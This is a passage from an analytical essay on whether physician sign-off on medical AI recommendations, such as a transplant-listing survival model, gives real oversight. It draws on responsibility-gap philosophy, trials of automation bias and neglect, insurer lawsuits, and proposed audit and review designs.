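A physician can be asked for her reasons and can lose her licence. Some participants in the interview study *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* argued that physicians should remain responsible for decisions because they are legally accountable for them. This argument is close to circular, since lawmakers could make someone else accountable.

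Giving physicians the last word may also excuse developers too easily. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe a physician who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after AI software has flagged it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it is more work, because she has to document and justify her choice, and the patient could suffer if the software was right.

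Philosophers have asked whether anyone would be responsible without the physician. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Matthias argues that when a machine keeps learning in use, neither can predict what it will do, so neither can justly be held responsible.

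One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to prevent false alarms. In a footnote, he considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this "the trivial solution" and rejects it because the software was meant for places without an expert. A transplant hospital has plenty of experts, so that objection doesn't apply there. But he also says that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, and this could apply to a physician who sees a survival prediction but not how the model produced it.

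Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extends the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have disclosed the risk and could not have predicted the aircraft's choice, the commander did not control that choice, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using such weapons would be unethical.

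Sparrow accepts that having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he thinks the problem returns when that person relies on AI for the facts, as when a fighter pilot fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile. A physician who signs a refusal because of a score is in much the same position.

Others have tried to close the responsibility gap without requiring someone to approve each case. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A hospital's medical director could do the same for a model. There would then be someone to blame, but Matthias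 also describes responsibility as the ability to explain one's intentions and beliefs. A director who had never seen the 72-year-old's file could explain the hospital's policy but not why it was right for that patient.

The hypothetical hospital may have no responsibility gap, because its model does not choose its own aims or move its own cut-off. Sparrow compares simpler weapons to long-range artillery, where those who decide to fire accept the risk that a shell will land off target. On that view, the people who bought the model and set the cut-off are responsible for its foreseeable mistakes. The argument from accountability mainly supports naming those people. It supports requiring a physician to approve each case only if she has enough information and freedom to control the result, because otherwise her signature makes her easy to blame for a result she could not control.

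### Trust

Patients may accept a decision more readily when a physician has checked it. In the focus groups of *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, many participants wanted the physician to assess the case independently as well as check that the AI output was plausible. They believed that physicians could consider a person's whole history.

That trust is misplaced if the check is a formality. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. A hospital misleads the 72-year-old if it lets her believe a physician has weighed her case when the physician only signed a form.

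The focus groups wanted real work by a physician, so this argument supports physician approval of each case only where the physician forms her own view. A hospital that can't provide that should tell patients how it uses the software and who will hear an appeal. Patients may trust software more as they gain experience with it, though Emanuel told Southwick that people are more forgiving of "death by human than death by machine".

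### When should the physician reject the advice?

Consultation, accountability and trust are reasons to involve a physician in the 72-year-old's case, but they don't help the physician decide whether to put the patient on the transplant list. She can justify rejecting the AI's advice only by pointing to an error, a missing fact or a question of values.

The physician might find that someone entered a test result wrongly, or that the developers had records of very few transplant recipients over 70. The prediction might also be too uncertain to support a firm recommendation. Gitau gives the example of a model that assigns a 52 per cent probability to one cell type and 48 per cent to another, but reports only the first. Similarly, if a patient's predicted survival fell slightly below the hospital's cut-off, the screen would show only a recommendation against listing, even if the margin of error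 extended well above the cut-off. The physician would then have good reason to rely more on her own examination of the patient.

Even if the prediction is sound and already reflects the patient's fitness, the physician may think the cut-off is too strict. An override would help this patient but leave the cut-off in place for similar patients whose physicians follow it. The physician would do better to ask the hospital to change the cut-off and suggest that the patient try another hospital in the meantime.

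## Does physician review catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Physician review can add errors as well as remove them, as the example in the previous section showed. Whether it helps depends on how often the model is wrong (e), what share of its errors the physician catches (c), and what share of its correct recommendations she wrongly overrides (f). Review reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

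The left side is the share of cases she puts right, and the right side is the share she spoils.

Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the physician corrects 40 per cent of its errors but overrides 5 per cent of its correct recommendations. In every 100 cases, she corrects 4 of the model's 10 errors and wrongly overrides 4.5 of its 90 correct recommendations, so the total rises from 10 errors to 10.5. Her review would reduce errors only if she overrode less than about 4.4 per cent of the correct recommendations.

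The condition weights all errors equally, but a transplant hospital might not. Suppose the physician reviews only refusals, and the hospital considers wrongly refusing a patient twice as harmful as wrongly listing one. With the same numbers, the 4 wrong refusals she corrects count as 8, which outweighs the 4.5 patients she wrongly lists.

A hospital can't measure these rates for the patients it refuses, but researchers can measure them in experiments by giving physicians cases with known answers and planting errors in the advice.

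### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent correctly, and the very experienced ones 45.5 per cent.

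With 30 per cent of the suggestions wrong, those figures put even the very experienced radiologists only just above the break-even point. They would correct about 14 wrong suggestions in every 100 images and spoil about 12 correct ones. The inexperienced radiologists would correct 6 and spoil 14, so they would have done better to copy every suggestion. This is a rough calculation, since BI-RADS ratings involve judgment and radiologists often disagree about them even without AI.

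Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found no clear evidence that explaining an AI model's predictions helps clinicians notice when the model is faulty. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and 9.1 points with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, but many clinicians did not take this as a warning.

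The pneumonia model's bias resembles the fault that would matter most to the 72-year-old woman in the hypothetical case. If the hospital's model gave age too much weight, her physician would have to notice a pattern across many patients while reviewing only her case.

More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received sound recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians given the flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning,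 compared with 84.9 per cent for the other group. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent.

If the three faulty cases account for the whole difference, the physicians still chose the correct diagnosis in roughly 60 per cent of them. This looks much better than the mammography result, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model. Some of the others may have avoided its errors because they never saw them.

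Physicians may also be able to catch more errors than they usually do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with a similar design and a newer model, simple warning cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and generative AI, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can look at the mammogram again, but a transplant physician who doubts a survival prediction cannot tell directly from examining her patient whether the patient would live for three more years or eight. Transplant physicians could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the radiologists, though nobody appears to have tested this for decisions to list patients.

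### When the advice is right

Physicians also make mistakes by giving good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Yet seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they relied on it less than its accuracy warranted. Rajpurkar calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The same physician could show both, by accepting a wrong suggestion about one patient and dismissing a correct one about another.

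Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar gap with GPT-4. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians who could use the model as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who had only their usual resources. The difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

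One possible reason was that the physicians didn't know how to get good answers from the model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in which some of the same researchers tested a remedy. They used the same cases and scoring, but instructed GPT-4 to give its own analysis, compare it with the physician's, point out where the two disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians in the analysis, 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and 43 answered first and could then revise their answers.

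The new system raised physicians' scores from 75 per cent with conventional resources to 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it gave the first. The AI alone scored between 87 and 90 per cent, depending on how the researchers summarised its results, but the difference between this and the assisted physicians' scores was not statistically significant. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion, but fell in 12.

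The physicians influenced the AI too. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. It did in 3 per cent of cases when the AI went first and in 48 per cent when the physician did, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake won't help her correct it, and the apparent agreement could make her more confident in it.

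A larger study from China found that AI help raised physicians' scores more, but left them further behind the AI working alone. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues had 250 physicians write treatment plans for complex lung cancer cases, and scored each plan against requirements a panel of senior specialists had set for that case. The physicians averaged 53.4 out of 100 without help and 66.3 with an AI system. Plans the system wrote alone, in the same format, scored 19.1 points higher than the assisted physicians' plans.

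Several of these researchers work for Medlinker, the company behind the system. The score also counts how many required points a plan covers, such as alternative treatments and when to use them, but a physician may know these without writing them down. The score does not measure whether a patient would have lived longer.

| Study | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
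| Goh and colleagues, written diagnostic cases | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, the same cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87–90% |
| Wang and colleagues, lung cancer plans | 53 points | 66 points | About 85 points |

Each of these experiments mainly compared physicians using AI with physicians working without it, and the AI usually helped. But a rule requiring physicians to approve a model's recommendations improves accuracy only if physicians using AI are more accurate than the AI alone. None of the three studies shows that they are.

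The result is not universal. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), cited in the previous section, covered 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. The combination also did better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between options. Deciding whether to list a patient is a choice between options, so the likely benefit of physician review depends heavily on whether transplant physicians predict survival better than the model does.

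In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled the available studies of clinicians using language models. They also found that clinicians working with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, though they consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. The clinicians' documentation improved, but 26 to 36 per cent of it still contained factual errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a clinician will reliably check what the software writes.

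### From written cases to real clinics

Most of these physicians worked from written cases, which are tidier than real practice because someone has already taken the patient's history, examined her and chosen which facts to include. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much of a physician's work, and that language models may have an advantage because they have learned from many similar texts. They describe their results as a source of hypotheses, not as confirmation of a clinical benefit. A physician who meets the 72-year-old could notice something missing from the model's inputs, which is impossible when working only from a written case. These experiments may therefore underestimate what physicians can add.

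The experiments may also overestimate how many errors physicians catch. The experimenters made the advice wrong in 30 or 50 per cent of cases because they needed enough errors to study. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a model that failed so often. If errors are rare, physicians have less reason to stay alert for them, and they have other patients waiting. The low scores show that physicians can be misled, but they don't measure how often physicians catch errors in ordinary practice.

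*Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study from clinical practice in which a computer had wrongly labelled heart traces as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10 per cent. A heart trace is fairly easy to check, though, and many clinicians have learned to read one without a computer.

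The Kenyan trial mentioned in the previous section tested a language model's advice in routine care in 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 clinicians with a tool called AI Consult to 51 without it, across 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. The clinicians were not physicians but clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The software also worked in the opposite direction from the hypothetical transplant model. It read what the clinician had entered in the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red light, which the clinician could ignore.

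The researchers' main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included symptoms that hadn't resolved, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI but was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more.

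The AI improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, said this may not have changed many outcomes because most patients were likely to recover anyway. His colleague Richard Riley said others would need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries. The findings are even weaker evidence about older people, since only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were over 55.

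The trial is more informative about how clinicians respond to advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool issued when it detected a serious problem in a clinician's entry. The panel rated 91.8 per cent of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

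Only 82 pieces of advice were rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 of those 716 responses must have been to advice that the panel had rated as safe. The main problem was therefore automation neglect. In terms of the break-even condition, the clinicians' f was high, and they had few errors to catch because little of the advice was bad. The figures cover only cases that set off a red alert, so they do not apply to the clinicians' work as a whole.

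A larger but less rigorous study of almost the same tool had a more favourable result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which has several authors from Penda Health, covered 39,849 visits at the company's clinics. Agweyu and colleagues say the tool improved documentation and adherence to clinical standards there, which reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Such a tool can help or mislead clinicians only if they use it, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that staff at the same clinics used an earlier version in only 46.8 per cent of consultations over three months in 2024.

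Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of those who did not, looking for signs of copying. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which the researchers treat as strong evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes.

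Breast screening is the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together in routine care. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most images to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that this approach detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with a similar rate of false alarms. The radiologists could look at each image for themselves. Biopsies later showed which women had cancer, while transplant physicians get no comparable feedback about the patients they refuse.

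### Skill loss

Physicians may also catch a smaller share of an algorithm's mistakes over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

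This may mean that doctors had become less observant when working without the software. But the researchers did not assign colonoscopies to AI at random, so the patients examined without it in the later period could have been different. The centres had also become busier. The detection rate in colonoscopies that did use AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the rate before the centres had the software. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many randomised trials have shown, the low figure suggests something besides lost skill had changed. The study covered only a few months and can't show whether the decline lasted.

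Even a modest loss of skill could matter when review corrects only about as many errors as it adds. In the invented example at the start of this section, a physician whose catch rate fell from 40 to 30 per cent would correct 3 errors per 100 cases instead of 4, while still adding 4.5 new ones. A transplant physician who always saw the model's prediction first might be at particular risk of losing skill, because she would have little practice in judging a patient's prospects without it.

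### Review in name only

In all these experiments, someone at least looked at the case. Reporting on US health insurers suggests that sometimes no one does, even when a physician's name is on the decision.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, describes a system called PxDx used by Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. PxDx compared the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once.

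Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine tests. It also said that PxDx did not prevent anyone from receiving care, because patients had already had the tests. A transplant refusal differs because it withholds the treatment itself, although some of Cigna's patients were left with the bill. Even if PxDx is not AI, doctors can also defer to a fixed rule.

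Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that the company had broken its promise to have a medical director decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. The ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had reviewed any particular claim.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, mentioned in the first section, concerns nH Predict, software from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. The families who sued in 2023 allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that older patients' own doctors considered necessary. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home while he still needed treatment, and his family then spent more than $10,000 a month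 on his care until he died about a year later.

The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted. If the report is accurate, staff had almost no freedom to override the algorithm. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that physicians make the decisions using Medicare's criteria.

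Official findings about UnitedHealth's refusals do not settle that dispute. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that the company's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company was automating more of its review process in those years, but the figures alone don't show that an algorithm caused the increase.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, because UnitedHealth had written in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

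The complaint's most widely repeated figure is a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict. The families base this on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be used as e for all the company's denials. If it is accurate, it is better evidence about c, because in nine out of ten challenged denials the first review had let through a decision that a second one reversed.

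## What makes a physician's review more than a signature?

A signature on a refusal shows only that a physician signed it. The hospital largely determines whether she could have done anything else. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for effective review, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to build in these conditions from a system's purchase until its retirement. The conditions are also one way to work out which "reasonable steps" California's AB 1979 might require.

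Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* that one serious shortfall can make a review ineffective. A clear explanation of a prediction doesn't help a physician who has no time to read it or no power to act on it. They developed the idea from 64 Reddit discussions, mostly among nurses and other health workers, and did not observe anyone reviewing AI output. It is still a theory, which hospitals could test.

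### Knowledge of the system

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) wants decision support to come with something like a drug label that gives its indications and contraindications. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* also asks for information about the model's training data, design and limitations. A label for the hypothetical survival model would list the inputs, describe the patients whose records the developers used, and report how accurate the predictions were for people over 70. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, adds that a clinician needs to know the model's uncertainty and its reasons for a recommendation.

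AB 2575, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made part of this a legal duty. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, the bill's April version required a written notice to each person using employer-provided decision support.

A hospital can check whether its physicians know which facts the model uses by asking them, for example, whether it uses heart tests. Repeated overrides that cite facts the model had already counted are also a sign that physicians lack this knowledge.

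### Time to assess the output

A physician who has to review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 1.6 minutes for each, provided she takes no breaks and sees no patients. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, she can complete 48, and reviewing all 300 that day would take seven physicians. An insurer might make that many decisions in a day. A transplant hospital is unlikely to, but its physicians have to fit their reviews of listing decisions around other work.

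The hospital therefore has to limit the number of reviews and set aside time for them. Its computer logs can show when it has failed to do so, for instance if physicians sign refusals seconds after opening the file or sign dozens at once. A long interval between opening and signing is weaker evidence of a careful review, because a file can stay open while nobody reads it.

Better software may not solve the problem. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic illnesses were following their treatment. The software showed each passage beside the charts that supported it, on a single page, so the physicians could check and edit as they read. They changed an estimated 8.3 per cent of the content and found one minor problem. They rated the drafts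 an average of 4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant as good as a report they would write themselves.

Even so, the physicians checked every report in full and reported no significant saving in time. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", because physicians who are responsible for a report feel they must verify all of it no matter how accurate the software is. The study was very small, and the researchers asked the physicians to rate the time saved instead of timing them. They also didn't plant any errors, so the study can't show how many a full check would catch.

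If the result holds more widely, hospitals can't assume that AI will free up the time needed to review its output. The physicians usually needed at least 15 minutes to write such a report by hand. A physician who took as long to check a draft could check at most 32 in eight hours. Atiku and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure this remaining work before they assume automation has created spare capacity.

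### Authority and the ability to intervene

A physician has authority if the hospital permits her to disagree with the model, and she can intervene if her disagreement changes what happens to the patient. A hospital can give her authority without the ability to intervene. Suppose its software takes patients off the selection team's agenda as soon as it predicts poor survival. The physician may be free to override the prediction, but the team won't discuss the patient until someone puts him back on the agenda.

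To give physicians authority, the hospital needs a written rule that they may override the model and a commitment not to penalise them for it. It also has to deal with the extra paperwork that Toro-Tobon and colleagues associate with overrides. The hospital could ask for written reasons whether or not the physician agrees with the model, although busy staff may paste in stock phrases. Targets for agreement with the model, like the one UnitedHealth managers reportedly set, are strong evidence that physicians lack authority, as are anonymous surveys in which physicians admit to signing refusals they disagreed with.

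Physicians need working controls to intervene. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says overseers need the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system. Staff must also be able to work safely without it, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. A hospital can test whether its controls work by tracing past overrides to see how many of those patients it went on to evaluate and list. If it listed almost none, overriding the system has little effect.

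The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* adds independence to the list of things a reviewer needs. A physician who helped choose the hospital's cut-off, for example, might be slow to conclude it was too strict.

### The case against relying on individual reviewers

Abulibdeh and colleagues describe human oversight of medical AI as largely symbolic and give three reasons why it fails. AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale. Oversight that assumes a single, neutral reviewer can miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. And clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the AI's output.

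The four conditions mainly address the constraints on clinicians. They do much less about the other two problems, which show up across many patients.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one input to their deliberations, that community-owned bodies have the power to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The first proposal would suit transplant medicine, where a team should already be discussing each candidate. The community-owned bodies could deal with patterns that no individual physician sees, but they would need access to the hospital's data and people able to analyse it. They would also have to consider whether patients would do better without the model, since physicians make mistakes without it too.

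*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that W. Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, also thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the individual reviewer but divides the work. In its framework, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many cases, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to require retraining. That seems a better plan for a transplant hospital than choosing between a physician and an auditor, because each can find mistakes the other would miss.

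An empty review may also weaken a patient's legal position. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) notes that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to claim that a person is involved. That claim may not always succeed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that formal human involvement may not be enough if a clinician routinely defers to the software.

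### Design choices and their costs

A hospital can require the physician to record her own judgment before she sees the model's advice. The record then shows whether the advice changed her mind, and she keeps practising judging a patient's prospects unaided. This takes extra time, and she may cling to a mistaken first impression. The closest test is the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The advice in that trial contained no deliberately planted errors, so the result can't show which order better protects against a faulty model.

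The hospital can also display the model's uncertainty. If the cut-off is 5 years and the model predicts that a patient will survive 4.5, the display would include the margin of error, say from 3 to 7 years. Developers would have to check that these margins are accurate for older patients in particular. If nearly every patient has a wide margin, physicians may stop paying attention to the margins.

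A third option is to have physicians review only the uncertain cases. *Beyond Benchmarks*, an article on evaluating medical AI, suggests that hospitals could eventually accept outputs predicted to be right, reject those predicted to be wrong, and have people review only the borderline ones. If 60 of the 300 recommendations were borderline, the physician would have 8 minutes for each instead of 1.6. But she would never see cases where the model was confident but wrong, such as a fit 72-year-old placed far below the cut-off because of her age. Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases would reveal some of these errors, though it would use some of the time saved. The Swedish breast screening trial was more cautious, because at least one radiologist still read each image.

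A second physician could read every refusal that the first one upholds. In the previous section's example, one physician corrected 4 wrong refusals and wrongly listed 4.5 patients for every 100 refusals reviewed. If a second physician has the same rates, judges independently and can also override, together they correct 6.4 wrong refusals and wrongly list 8.8 patients. If wrong refusals again count double, the net benefit rises only from 3.5 to 4.0, and the second physician has to read more than 90 files. A more accurate second physician would help more, but one who could see the first physician's signature might simply go along with it.

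No trial appears to have tested any of these measures on decisions to list patients for transplant. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a procedure for measuring how AI assistance affects people's performance before an organisation starts to use it. A hospital could compare forms of review in the same way.

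### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but a low rate can mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking it. Here are two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 recommendations:

| | Good model, attentive physician | Poor model, inattentive physician |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 16 |
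| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 | 4 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 2 | 184 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 2 per cent. Auditors who checked only the overrides would find most of them justified at both hospitals, and would miss the 184 errors at the second. Auditors also need to examine a sample of the cases where the physician agreed with the model, preferably before seeing the model's advice.

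Planted test cases measure the physician's attention more directly. Suppose each hospital adds 50 recommendations with known errors to the ordinary workload over several months. At the rates in the table, the attentive physician would catch 45 of them and the inattentive one 4. Each hospital would also need to plant cases with correct advice to find out how often the physician rejects it.

The planted errors need to be unambiguous. Nobody knows exactly how long a real patient would survive after a transplant, but the hospital can insert another patient's blood results or a diagnosis that the scans contradict. This tests whether the physician notices faulty inputs, but it is a weaker test of whether she would recognise a subtle bias against older people. The tests take up review time, and the hospital has to make sure no fictional patient gets onto a real list. It should also tell physicians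 in advance that it runs these tests, which they may otherwise see as a trap.

To find errors in the model itself, the hospital can start with what *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment. The software makes predictions in the background, no one involved in the patient's care sees them, and the hospital later compares them with what happened. This is particularly useful for transplants because the team will list some patients whom the model's predictions would have ruled out, and the outcomes of those who receive a transplant show whether its predictions for them were too pessimistic. However, checking a prediction of long-term survival takes years.

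### Before the physician signs the refusal

In the hypothetical case, the physician should examine the 72-year-old and write down her own view before she opens the model's recommendation. The screen should then show the predicted survival and its margin of error, the cut-off, the inputs, and the model's record with patients in their seventies. If the developers had data on only a few such patients, the screen should show that too. She can then look for grounds to reject the recommendation.

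The physician must also be able to correct a wrong test result and run the model again. She must be able to put the refusal on hold while she orders an exercise test, and to recommend listing without permission from the people who set the cut-off. She should be able to take the case to the full selection team. If she runs out of time, the software must not send the refusal by default.

A physician who still agrees with the model should give a reason that refers to the patient, because "predicted survival below cut-off" only repeats the model's output. If she writes that the patient's lung disease makes surgery too dangerous, another doctor can check whether that is true.

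## How do organ allocation scores work, and how does age enter them?

Age affects organ allocation scores differently mainly because the scores are designed for different purposes. If the hospital had listed the 72-year-old woman for a kidney, her rank for some kidneys would have depended on a score in which age is usually the largest term. If she had needed a liver, her US score would have been the same at 35 as at 72. If she had needed a lung, her age would have affected two predictions used in the score, which could have moved her rank in opposite directions.

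### Urgency, survival and benefit

An urgency score gives priority to the patient likely to die soonest without a transplant. A survival score gives priority to the patient likely to live longest with one. A benefit score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one, and gives priority to the patient with the largest difference.

In this invented example, three patients could all use the same organ, and for simplicity the predictions are certain:

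| Patient | Age | Years of life without transplant | Years of life with transplant | Years gained | Years gained within the next five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 50 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Carl | 30 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

Ann ranks first on urgency, Carl on survival and Ben on benefit. The last column covers only the first five years, as the UK's TBS does. Carl would live through all five years with or without a transplant, so his benefit falls to zero, and Ann moves from last place on benefit to first.

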